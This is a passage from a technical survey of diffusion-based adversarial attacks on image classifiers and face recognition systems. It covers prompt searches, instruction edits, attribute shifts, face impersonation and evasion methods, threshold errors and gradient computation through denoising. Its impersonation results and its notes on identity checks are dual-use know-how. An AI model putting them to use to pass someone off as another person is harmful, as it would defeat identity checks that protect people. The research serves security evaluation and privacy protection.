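In an ablation, ten volunteers rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the target animal was present in adversarial pictures. Pictures from the full search averaged 8.1 and those from a search without the CLIP term averaged 3.3, although every prompt in both groups named the animal. A search over ordinary words can therefore remove the subject of a picture even when the prompt names it, because the other words may displace it in the generated picture.

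The size of the improvement is a little surprising given how little weight the CLIP term has. If the search scores each prompt on eight pictures, as the final test did, one more misclassified picture adds 0.125 to the objective, while the CLIP term adds at most 0.1. The CLIP term probably helps mainly by breaking ties between prompts that fool the classifier equally often.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same genetic search to build a test for vision-language models, which take both images and text. One of its prompts is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

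### Editing a photograph by instruction

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) edits an existing photograph, whereas both methods above generate a new picture. It uses InstructPix2Pix, a latent diffusion model that takes a photograph and a written instruction such as "make it in snow". The attacker keeps the instruction fixed and searches over how much the photograph and the instruction each influence the result.

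InstructPix2Pix uses classifier-free guidance twice. Write $\epsilon(c,l)$ for its noise prediction given the photograph $c$ and the instruction $l$, with $\varnothing$ for a missing input. Instruct2Attack multiplies each of the two guidance terms by an array of factors, $a$ and $b$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)+s_I\,a\odot[\epsilon(c,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)]+s_T\,b\odot[\epsilon(c,l)-\epsilon(c,\varnothing)]$$

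The scales are $s_I=1.5$ for the photograph and $s_T=7.5$ for the instruction. Suppose the three predictions for one entry of the latent are 0.10 with no input, 0.30 with the photograph and 0.34 with both the photograph and the instruction. An ordinary edit has $a=b=1$ and gives $0.10+0.30+0.30=0.70$. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the result is $0.10+0.15+0.06=0.31$.

Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can only turn guidance down, by a different amount for each of the 4,096 entries of the latent. It starts from all ones and takes up to 200 PGD steps of size 0.1 on the factors, regenerating the image in 20 denoising steps each time. Lowering $a$ lets the photograph fade, so Liu and colleagues limit the LPIPS distance from the original to 0.3. The loss is

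$$\mathcal L_{ce}-100\,\max(0,\ \mathrm{LPIPS}-0.3)$$

and a final adjustment of the two scales brings back any image that still exceeds the limit.

Four of the editing instructions were general, for night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo. GPT-4 wrote a fifth for each photograph, using a caption to propose a simple edit that kept the object's category. For a photograph of two white dogs in a yellow tub, it proposed filling the tub with water.

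The table shows the remaining accuracy (%) of Swin-L, a large transformer, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The accuracy under attack is an average over the five instructions. StAdv is an older attack that warps the image slightly.

| Swin-L | Unaltered photographs | AutoAttack (4/255) | StAdv | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 85.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.9 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 5.0 |
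| Behind DiffPure | 81.4 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

Liu and colleagues describe Instruct2Attack as lowering the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 59.56% to 4.98%. But 59.56% is the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, and it scored 78.9% on clean photographs. Instruct2Attack was also allowed much larger changes, such as turning day into night, while AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 4/255, which is invisible.

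The table has no column for the same edits without the attack ($a=b=1$). A sketch of a dog is harder to classify than a photograph of one, so some of the errors would have occurred anyway, and it is unclear how much the learned factors add.

Normally trained models usually held up slightly better than adversarially trained ones. ConvNeXt-L, for example, kept 9.3% accuracy with normal training and 5.0% with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues think this is because their images are close to natural ones, on which adversarial training lowers accuracy. That is plausible, since the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L was also 5.6 points worse on clean photographs. DiffPure gave more protection, but only when the attack was not adapted to it. In a test with 200 images and the snow instruction, adapting the attack to DiffPure reduced Swin-B's accuracy from 52.0% to 20.5% and ResNet-50's from 52.5%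 to 9.0%.

A written instruction leaves most of a scene unspecified, so the same words can produce many different pictures, which makes the search unstable. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) stabilizes the optimization with a sampler that coarsely predicts where the language-guided process is heading. It also supplies context missing from the instruction. *VENOM* (2025) can also start from a text prompt alone, but it adds its adversarial signal during the denoising steps, with momentum, so it works more like AdvDiff than like a search over language.

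### Named attributes inside the denoiser

Many diffusion models denoise with a U-Net, which compresses its input through progressively smaller layers and then expands it again. The features of the smallest layer, the bottleneck in the middle, are called h-space. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) summarises earlier findings by Kwon and colleagues that h-space is roughly linear and behaves consistently across denoising steps. Moving the features along a fixed direction can therefore strengthen or weaken an attribute such as smiling.

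Zeyu Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, build an attack on such dials. (They are not the AdvDiff team, whose first author is Xuelong Dai.) They argue that AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser look unnatural because both act on noisy images late in sampling, when only fine detail remains to be decided. SemDiff starts from random noise and shifts the bottleneck features $h_t$ instead:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_{0|t}(h_t+\Delta h_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z$$

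The shift affects only the clean-image estimate. The sampler adds back noise from the unaltered prediction, because changes to both would largely cancel out.

The attack has two stages. In the first, a small network learns the shift $\Delta h_t$ for one attribute. Its training loss uses CLIP to compare two directions, the change in the picture and the change in a caption, for example from "face" to "smiling face":

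$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

Another term keeps the edited estimate close to the unedited one, and a third trains the shift to mislead the victim classifier. In the second stage, SemDiff adds up the shifts for several attributes and optimizes their weights together. Several small changes can be enough to mislead the classifier, whereas a single attribute would need a large, obvious change. A penalty keeps the weights small, and a second classifier must still recognise the true class.

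In one reported case, where the victim classifier labelled a generated dog a cat, the weights were 0.0054 for "fur of cat", 0.0140 for "pointed ears of cat" and 0.0420 for "short snout of cat". In another, where a face's label changed from female to male, the largest weights were −0.2754 for smiling, 0.1284 for a strong jawline and −0.1005 for big round eyes, so the face smiled less and had a stronger jaw. Zeyu Dai and colleagues report that, over four tasks with pictures of faces, animals and ImageNet objects, their attack succeeded more often than earlier attacks and made less noticeable changes.

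Both cases also show the main difficulty with the method, which is that the edit can change the image's true label. An attribute such as "pointed ears of cat" is part of what makes an animal a cat, so increasing its weight brings the victim classifier's prediction closer to being correct. The second classifier is meant to prevent this, but the attack can succeed only where the two classifiers disagree, and nothing ensures that the second one is right. The face example is more doubtful because a generated face belongs to no real person. Its true label can only be how people see it, and a stronger jaw may change that too.

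### How well the words describe the change

The claim that these attacks are easier to interpret holds best for the prompt search, which outputs a sentence that anyone can use to generate new pictures or find matching photographs. SD-NAE outputs a vector near "broccoli" that matches no word, so the only way to learn what changed is to look at the pictures, which differ in colour, background, viewpoint and style all at once. Instruct2Attack uses a readable instruction, such as "Make it at night", but the attacker chooses it before the attack begins, and the error may instead come from the 8,192 factors that the search adjusts. SemDiff's attributes have names, but it trains each shift partly against the victim classifier, so a shift labelled "short snout" may include changes unrelated to snouts.

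There is less evidence that these images are natural than the example pictures suggest. A readable prompt can still describe something that hardly exists, and green was the most common colour among the animals in Zhu and colleagues' successful attacks. The photographs from Google are the best evidence that any of this applies to ordinary images, but they cover only some of the words, and even without an attack one might have suspected that fog and unusual poses cause misclassification.

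Editing an image through text does not guarantee that its subject stays the same. The volunteers' average rating of 3.3 is the clearest measurement of how badly a search can alter the subject without another constraint. The safeguards are mostly other networks: CLIP in the prompt search, LPIPS in Instruct2Attack and a second classifier in SemDiff. LPIPS is the least suitable because it measures how different two images look, not what they show. Adding a snowstorm to a photo of a dog can exceed the LPIPS limit without changing the dog, while a small change to the snout can stay well within the limit even if it makes the dog look like another breed.

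When the request is a text prompt, it can be unclear what counts as an error. The prompt "dog", for example, covers 118 ImageNet categories. With plain prompts, Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier misclassified 29.2% of dog pictures, but it misclassified none after fine-tuning on ten balanced classes. They attribute the difference to the imbalance between ImageNet's categories. For such cases, the 2025 work on instruction uncertainty proposes using a taxonomy of labels to fix in advance how far a label must be from the requested one to count as wrong.

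## Adversarial faces against face recognition systems

Errors are easier to define in face recognition, because the system only has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, which it does by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. Diffusion attacks on faces use much the same methods as attacks on classifiers, but they try to change that score, and their reported success depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

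### Embeddings, similarity scores and thresholds

A face recognition network has to work for people who were not in its training data, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of names. It turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of one person's photographs together and moves those of different people apart. The system then compares two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

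$$\mathrm{sim}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{h(x_1)\cdot h(x_2)}{\|h(x_1)\|\,\|h(x_2)\|}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. In face verification, the system accepts two photographs as showing the same person if their score is above a threshold $\tau$. In face identification, it compares one photograph with every photograph in a gallery and ranks the gallery photographs by score.

The threshold is set to give a chosen false-accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. For a rate of 1%, it is the score that only 1% of a large sample of such pairs exceed. A lower rate needs a higher threshold, which also rejects more genuine matches. Most diffusion work on faces uses a rate of 1% and the same four recognition networks, with thresholds of 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.409 for FaceNet. A score of 0.35 would count as a match on every network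 except FaceNet.

*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Let $x$ be a person's photograph, $x'$ the altered version and $x_a$ a photograph of someone else.

- Impersonation succeeds if $\mathrm{sim}(x',x_a)>\tau$, so that the system takes the person for someone else.
- Evasion, which many papers call dodging, succeeds if $\mathrm{sim}(x',x)<\tau$, so that the system no longer recognises the person.

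The attacker follows the gradient of the similarity score, whereas an attack on a classifier follows the gradient of a label's log-probability. Making a photograph match the target does not guarantee that it stops matching the original person, or vice versa. On IRSE50, for example, an altered photograph that scores 0.30 with the target and 0.50 with the original person matches both.

### Identity checks and unwanted tracking

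An altered photograph could let someone pass an identity check as another person, and *Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents its attack as a way to study that security risk. Such alterations could also help people who post photographs online avoid being identified from them by a company or government, which is the purpose of DiffProtect and of the makeup method proposed in *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

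The privacy methods mostly optimise for impersonation. Sun and colleagues call this the more efficient form of protection, but a user who wants privacy needs evasion, because a photograph that matches a stranger may still match its owner. Most of the success rates below do not measure how often that happens.

### What each attack changes

Adv-Diffusion leaves the middle of the face mostly alone. A face-parsing network separates the eyes, nose and mouth, which people rely on to recognise one another, from the hair, accessories and background. The attack gives the first group to an inpainting diffusion model as a condition and lets the model regenerate the rest. Decheng Liu and colleagues assume that recognition networks also use these surroundings, so changes there can mislead the network while people still see the same person. After each denoising step, the attack adds

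$$s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{\tilde z_0}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal D(\tilde z_0),\,x_a\big)$$

to the latent. Here $\tilde z_0$ is the clean-image estimate, $\mathcal D$ is the decoder, $\Sigma_t$ is the step's noise level and $s=300$. This is close to AdvDiff's update, but it gives the recognition network a clean estimate and does not differentiate through the denoising network.

In their ablation against IR152 on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the two safeguards reduced attack success somewhat but greatly improved the images. The full attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with an FID of 15.3. Without the shrinking factor $\Sigma_t$, success rose to 71.1% and FID to 62.4. Without the mask, success was 59.1% and FID was 55.2.

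DiffProtect uses a diffusion autoencoder to encode a face photograph as a semantic code and a noise map. The semantic code holds high-level features such as expression and face shape, and the noise map, obtained by DDIM inversion, holds the remaining detail. The attack keeps the noise map fixed and runs 50 PGD steps on the semantic code, changing each entry by at most 0.03. At every step, it regenerates the face from the altered code or, in a faster version, estimates it with a single denoising step. This resembles the latent searches of ACA and DiffAttack, except that it changes the semantic code instead of the noise.

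The semantic code can also change features that people use to recognise someone. In one example, the protected face took on the heart shape of the target's face. Jiang Liu and colleagues add an optional loss that keeps the outlines of facial regions in place. They also asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely it was that the original and protected faces belonged to the same person, using 50 images with ten workers each:

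| Largest change to the code | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 8.9 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The default of 0.03 already weakens the resemblance. Without a rating for two ordinary photographs of the same person, it is hard to say how far 7.0 is below normal.

DiffAM disguises its adversarial changes as makeup. It starts from a reference photograph of a face wearing makeup and fine-tunes a diffusion model to remove the makeup, guided by the captions "face with makeup" and "face without makeup". The difference between the two versions in CLIP's image space gives the direction in which makeup changes a face. A second diffusion model, fine-tuned on 200 portraits, learns to move faces in that direction, with a colour-matching loss for three facial regions and a loss that raises similarity to the target on three surrogate networks.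 DiffAM inverts photographs only to step 60, because the last denoising steps determine fine details such as makeup. Inverting to step 200 raised FID from 26.1 to 47.3.

The highest published success rates against face recognition systems come from DiffAIM, introduced by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*. Like SCA, it stores the noise of every step so that the sampler can reconstruct the original photograph. It applies guidance only in the last 20 of 100 steps, when the recognition network's attention narrows to the eyes, nose and cheeks. Guiding all 100 steps raised the success rate but left visible artifacts. DiffAIM also gives more weight to whichever surrogate model is hardest to fool.

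Two methods from 2026 use newer ways of controlling the generator. *Adv-TGD* guides impersonation with text and optimises against three surrogate networks, with a fourth as the victim. *DiffAttack*, unrelated to Jianqi Chen and colleagues' method of the same name, trains small LoRA matrices inside the denoising network to steer it towards another identity.

### Gains over GAN-based makeup

These papers all compare their methods with AMT-GAN, a makeup-transfer attack from 2022. The table gives each paper's results for its own method and for AMT-GAN. The success rate is how often an attack impersonated a chosen target on CelebA-HQ, averaged over the recognition networks. Each network was hidden from the attack when it was the victim. Each test used 1,000 photographs.

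| Method | Networks | Success (%) | FID | AMT-GAN success (%) | AMT-GAN FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Diffusion | 4 | 61.8 | 15.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| DiffProtect | 3 | 72.2 | 27.6 | 51.9 | 31.1 |
| DiffAM | 4 | 75.8 | 26.1 | 44.9 | 34.4 |
| DiffAIM | 4 | 90.0 | 15.6 | 44.9 | 43.8 |

Each diffusion method beats AMT-GAN on both attack success and FID in its own paper. None of the papers compares the methods at equal success, which would be the fairest test of image quality. The closest comparison is the version of DiffProtect with the stronger face-shape loss, which succeeded 61.9% of the time with an FID of 24.4. This version has about half of DiffProtect's original lead over AMT-GAN in success but a larger advantage in FID, so DiffProtect would probably still have the better FID at equal success.

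Jiang Liu and colleagues also ran their method with a GAN autoencoder in place of the diffusion model. On CelebA-HQ, the attack success rate fell from 60.7% to 33.0% against IRSE50, from 37.5% to 16.5% against IR152 and from 62.0% to 41.1% against MobileFace. This test comes closer to isolating the generator's effect than a comparison with AMT-GAN, which has a different objective. But the two autoencoders have different codes, so limits of 0.02 on one and 0.1 on the other do not allow comparable changes, and a larger limit for the GAN version might have closed some of the gap. They report no FID for the GAN version.

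Newer GAN attacks are also much stronger than AMT-GAN. Averaged over CelebA-HQ and LADN, a second set of 332 faces, DiffAIM succeeded 86.1% of the time, GIFT 81.3%, DiffAM 77.9%, CLIP2Protect 64.9% and AMT-GAN 52.8%. GIFT, which edits a face through an inverted GAN, beat the diffusion-based DiffAM. DiffAIM led GIFT by less than five points, but its FID was much better, at 15.6 against 46.2.

Baseline results vary too much between papers to establish how large the gains are. The success rate of AMT-GAN, a makeup GAN, against IR152 on CelebA-HQ is 10.4% in the Adv-Diffusion experiments, 35.1% in DiffAM's and 41.9% in DiffProtect's, although all three nominally set a false-accept rate of 1%. Sun and colleagues measured a better FID for DiffAM than for AMT-GAN (26.1 against 34.4), but Liqin Wang and colleagues measured a worse one (71.5 against 43.8).

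### Thresholds that do not fit the images

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, identified a likely source of inflated success rates. They read the evaluation code or documentation of thirteen face-protection methods and found that ten relied on the same four threshold values. The earliest copy they could date is from 2021, and no paper explains where the values came from.

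A threshold only gives the stated false-accept rate if the system prepares images in the same way as when someone calculated it. Deployed systems find the face, locate landmarks on it, rotate and scale it to a standard position and crop. Adv-Diffusion, DiffProtect and DiffAM shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size instead. Whole photographs of strangers share framing and background, so their embeddings are more alike and more of them pass the old thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured this on 500 unaltered faces from FFHQ, a set of portraits from the web:

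| Network | Inherited threshold | Correct threshold, aligned faces | Correct threshold, whole photographs | False accepts at inherited threshold, whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 5.4% |

The error overstates the success of impersonation attacks and understates the success of evasion attacks. Suppose an altered whole photograph scores 0.35 with another picture on MobileFace. This is a match under the inherited threshold but not under the correct one. Using the inherited threshold therefore wrongly counts the attack as a successful impersonation if the other picture shows the target, or as a failed evasion if it shows the owner.

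When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation attacks and corrected the thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. The diffusion method had almost no advantage over the GAN in this test. However, even before the correction, their success rate for DiffAM was far below the 75.8% that Sun and colleagues report. Using all five reference makeups closed only 15% of that gap, and the rest remains unexplained. The drop in success rates is better evidence than the rates themselves, because it compares the same images under two thresholds.

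Aligning the faces made little difference to these two attacks with the right thresholds. AMT-GAN lost 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and DiffAM gained 8.1, mostly on MobileFace. Alignment may weaken Adv-Diffusion more, because that attack puts most of its changes in the hair and background, and the aligned crop keeps only about 61% of an FFHQ photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not run Adv-Diffusion, so this is a conjecture.

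### Results on commercial services

Several papers submit their images to Face++ and Aliyun, commercial services that score from 0 to 100 how confident they are that two faces belong to the same person. On Face++, DiffProtect's altered faces averaged 62.8 against their targets on CelebA-HQ and 58.0 on FFHQ, while DiffAM averaged about 70 and DiffAIM about 72. On Aliyun, DiffAM averaged about 50 and DiffAIM about 55. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports high average scores on both services.

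These averages are hard to turn into success rates. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) uses matching thresholds of 74 for Face++ and 80 for Amazon's service. By that standard, the average DiffAIM score on Face++ is just too low to count as impersonating the target, although some individual images may pass. The share of images above the service's threshold would be much more informative than the mean. The averages also leave out the score against the owner's real photograph, which a privacy user needs to know.

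Parlayıcı and colleagues measured evasion on commercial services, but only for attacks that add noise to pixels. In one test, MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum, had a 72.0% success rate under the usual whole-photograph evaluation. Face++ failed to match only 13.1% of the same images, close to the 13.0% predicted by an evaluation with aligned faces. On Amazon's service, the corresponding figures were 72.0% and 8.0%. Diffusion attacks change larger features and may survive alignment better, as DiffAM did, but their results on commercial services need the same check.

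### Identity checks in practice

The published success rates overstate the danger to a careful identity check. A false-accept rate of 1% would let through one stranger in a hundred without any attack, and a bank or border agency would want a much stricter setting. Face++, for instance, documents a threshold for one false accept in a thousand. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder, but none of the four diffusion papers in the table reports how quickly its attack's success rate falls as the threshold rises.

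Many identity checks also test for liveness by looking for signs of a real person in front of the camera. The experiments with Adv-Diffusion, DiffProtect, DiffAM and DiffAIM compare digital image files and include no liveness test. To get past such a test, an attacker would have to substitute the altered image for the live camera view or reproduce the changes on a real face. The evidence is therefore more relevant to services that accept an uploaded photograph.

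### Protection after the photograph is online

Using these methods for privacy is harder than using them for impersonation. An impostor needs to succeed only once, against the system in use that day, while a protected photograph stays online and has to resist every later system. Its owner can't alter the copies other people have already saved.

The best evidence on newer face recognition systems comes from noise attacks. Parlayıcı and colleagues took photographs altered to fool the four usual networks and tested them on three newer networks that no attack had used as surrogates. With aligned faces, MI-FGSM's evasion rate was 24.4% on the old networks and 1.9% on the new ones. The rate for their own stronger attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell from 86.0% to 35.1%. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* similarly reports that earlier perturbation methods had become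 much less effective on commercial services than their original papers claimed, and attributes this to updates to those services. Differences in test conditions could explain part of that decline, whereas Parlayıcı and colleagues compared old and new networks on identical images.

A tracker would also search a collection of photographs, not just compare two. *Protego* (2025) tests its protection with an intruder who has a photograph of one of 20 protected celebrities and searches for more pictures of that person in a database that also contains many other people. Among the diffusion papers, Liqin Wang and colleagues come closest to this test, with a gallery of 500 people and four impersonation targets. DiffAIM's target appeared among the top five matches in 84.2% of searches but came first in only 35.0%, compared with 27.9% for DiffAM. In the other 65% of searches, another face came first,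 and it may often have been the owner's. The results do not report how often the owner came first, which would show whether the photograph still leads a tracker to its owner.

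## Getting gradients through many denoising steps, and what it costs

ACA, DiffAttack and SD-NAE all change something that enters the sampler before denoising begins. To find out how such a change affects the classifier's answer, the attacker has to pass the classifier's gradient back through every denoising step. A sampler with 50 steps behaves like a single network 50 times as deep as the denoiser, and ordinary differentiation of such a network can fill the memory of any single graphics card. Attackers have found several ways round this, some exact but slow and others fast but wrong. (AdvDiff's main guidance avoids the problem because it takes the gradient at the current sample and adds it right there.)

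### One matrix per denoising step

Suppose the sampler is deterministic and write $J_t=\partial x_{t-1}/\partial x_t$ for the matrix that describes how one denoising step responds to small changes in its input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the starting noise is

$$\nabla_{x_T}\mathcal L=J_T^\top\,J_{T-1}^\top\cdots J_1^\top\;\nabla_{x_0}\mathcal L$$

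For DDIM, each matrix has two parts:

$$J_t=a_t I+b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t},\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}},\quad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The first part rescales every entry by the same amount. The second contains the derivative of the denoising network, which is the expensive part.

For a latent with 4,096 entries, each matrix has almost 17 million, so software doesn't compute the full matrices. Backpropagation starts with the vector $\nabla_{x_0}\mathcal L$, multiplies it by $J_1^\top$ one network layer at a time, then by $J_2^\top$, and so on. The derivative of a nonlinear layer depends on the layer's input, so backpropagation needs the inputs to every such layer. The sampler computes step $T$ first, and the backward pass reaches it last. Unless the software recomputes the layer inputs, it has to store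 them for all $T$ steps, so memory use grows in proportion to $T$.

### A 20-step example

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking gradients through 5 denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory, or about 5 GB per step, with a 2 GB diffusion model for 256-by-256 images. Suppose a sampler takes 20 steps with this model, each with one noise prediction, and that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass.

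- With full storage, the sampler runs forward 20 times and keeps everything, then runs backward 20 times.
- With checkpointing, the first 20 forward passes keep only the image at each step, which takes less than 1 MB. The software then reloads the image $x_1$, repeats the last denoising step with its layer values, passes the gradient back through that step and deletes the values. It does the same for $x_2$ and continues up to $x_{20}$.
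- With a one-step estimate, the network predicts the finished image directly from $x_{20}$, and the gradient passes back through that single prediction.

| Method | Network passes | Memory for layer values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storage | 40 | 100 GB | exact |
| Checkpointing | 60 | 5 GB | exact |
| One-step estimate | 2 | 5 GB | approximate |

Checkpointing cuts memory by a factor of 20 for 50% more computation. The one-step estimate takes a thirtieth of the computation, but it predicts the final image from almost pure noise. DiffProtect's faster version uses this kind of estimate.

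The attacker can also use fewer denoising steps. DiffAttack uses only 5, which would need a quarter of the memory for full storage. Memory use also depends on image size. SD-NAE needs only 22 GB for its 20 steps, but its images are much smaller.

### Exact gradients by recomputation

Most of the work on exact gradients concerns purification defences such as DiffPure, which put a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. An attacker who knows about the defence has to differentiate through it, which takes the same mathematics as attacking the starting noise.

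Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, apply checkpointing to the whole purification process. During the forward pass, they move every intermediate image and the random noise the sampler added at that step to main memory. They save the noise because a recomputed step would otherwise use a new random draw, and the gradient would belong to a different run. Memory for layer values no longer depends on the number of steps. Memory for the saved images still grows with each step, but it is tiny by comparison.

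Kang and colleagues (2023) had already used nearly the same procedure in *DiffAttack*, an attack on purification unrelated to Jianqi Chen and colleagues' method of the same name. Kang's segment-wise backpropagation keeps the intermediate samples and computes the layer values for one step at a time, releasing them before moving to the next. In principle this gives the exact gradient too, but it is slow, as *VideoPure* (2025), a purification defence for video classifiers, also points out.

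An exact gradient can still be hard to use. If every step shrinks the gradient by 10% in some direction, 12% of it is left after 20 steps and 0.003% after 100. If every step enlarges it by 10%, it grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Kang and colleagues therefore add a second loss that compares images at intermediate steps, which gives the attack a gradient that has not passed through the whole chain. Du and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, since it no longer follows the classification loss alone.

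### The adjoint method

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and used the adjoint method to compute gradients for attacking it. They treat denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation, which combines a smooth drift with random noise. The gradient obeys a second equation of the same type. The adjoint method starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient there, and solves both equations together in the opposite direction, back to the noisy image. It reconstructs the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps, but it does not save time.

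Nie and colleagues note that the result matches the true gradient closely if the solver's numerical error is small. But a solver with finite steps does not return along exactly the same path. Suppose that each step of the sampler increases a pixel value by 10%. A solver that takes the same step in reverse subtracts 10%, so one step out and back turns 1 into 0.99, and 20 steps out and back turn 1 into 0.82. The method then evaluates each matrix $J_t$ at an image that the sampler never produced. Checkpointing avoids this error by reloading the original images.

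### A shorter sampler for the attack

Lee and Kim compute exact gradients, but through a sampler with fewer steps than the one they are attacking. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), they attack DiffPure, which on CIFAR-10 denoises from time 0.1 to 0 in 100 steps of 0.001. For the attack they raise the step size to 0.005, which leaves 20 steps and makes it feasible to store the full computation graph. They do the same for GDMP, another purification defence, which purifies each image four times with 36 denoising steps each time. Their substitute uses 6 steps each time, which reduces the total from 144 to 24.

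The error depends on how much the short sampler's output differs from the long one's. Both use the same network and follow roughly the same path, so a change that survives 20 large steps will often survive 100 small ones. *ADBM* (2024) still classes the method as an insufficient test of DiffPure, because it does not compute the full gradient of the real defence.

### Replacing the product with a constant

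ACA searches over the noise at the start of a 50-step sampler. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues found that storing all the steps overflowed the memory, so they approximated the whole product of matrices. They rearranged the shortcut formula to give $z_0$ in terms of $z_t$, and differentiated it as if the noise in the formula were fixed:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

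The approximation drops the part of each matrix $J_t$ that contains the network, leaving only the factors $a_t$, whose product is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. This is about 14.58 at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion.

The value 14.58 has no effect on the attack because ACA divides each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values before adding it to the momentum term, which cancels any constant factor. In practice, ACA treats the gradient at the finished image as the gradient at the starting noise.

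Attacks on purification have long used the same approximation under the name BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation). BPDA usually assumes for the backward pass that purification leaves the image unchanged, so the gradient at the purified image serves as the gradient at the input (*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2025). AdvDiff's second form of guidance, which adds the finished image's gradient to the starting noise, effectively makes the same approximation, although Dai and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. AdvDiff does not normalise the gradient, so its scale $a$ does matter.

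A small example shows the kind of error that results. Take "images" with only two entries, distributed as a Gaussian around zero. They vary a lot when both entries rise or fall together (standard deviation 1) and little when one rises as the other falls (standard deviation 0.1). For this distribution the correct noise prediction has an exact formula. With many fine steps, DDIM stretches or shrinks the starting noise by the standard deviation in each direction, so the product of the matrices is

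$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the classifier's gradient at the finished image is $(1,\,-0.5)$. With Stable Diffusion's noise level at the start, the three methods give:

| Method | Gradient at the starting noise |
|---|---|
| Exact product | (0.325, 0.175) |
| One-step estimate | (0.018, 0.017) |
| Constant 14.58 | (14.58, −7.29) |

The constant gives the second entry the wrong sign. Lowering that entry of the image would raise the classifier's loss, but the sampler couples the two entries, and raising both entries of the noise increases the loss most. An attack that uses only signs, as ACA does, would move in the direction $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,1)$, which raises the loss only 30% as much. The one-step estimate has the right signs but is only about 1/18 to 1/10 of the right size. It also loses most of the difference between the entries, much as early clean-image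 estimates lose fine detail.

Results on real images point the same way. ACA's shortcut is good enough to fool its surrogate most of the time, but SCA and APA both succeeded more often without it. (APA's full-gradient version also uses fewer steps, which may explain part of its gain.)

### When a wrong gradient makes a defence look strong

A wrong gradient makes an attack on an undefended classifier fail more often. When the attack is used to test a defence, the same kind of failure looks like robustness. The classifier's accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the best attack, and a poor gradient can make that bound far too high.

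DiffPure is the clearest case. Du and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 and averaging each gradient over 20 random purifications. The table compares their results with earlier ones for the same continuous-time version of the defence.

| Attack on DiffPure | Remaining accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method, as first published with DiffPure | 70.6 |
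| Purification attack of Kang and colleagues, as first published | 46.9 |
| The same attack, rerun by Du and colleagues, one purification per image | 55.5 |
| The same attack, rerun, average of 50 purifications | 61.6 |
| Exact gradients, one purification per image | 45.7 |
| Exact gradients, average of 50 purifications | 42.8 |

The accuracy reported with the adjoint method was 25 to 28 points too high. Nie and colleagues had claimed an advantage over adversarial training of at most 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 under this kind of attack, so after the correction their defense does clearly worse than it.

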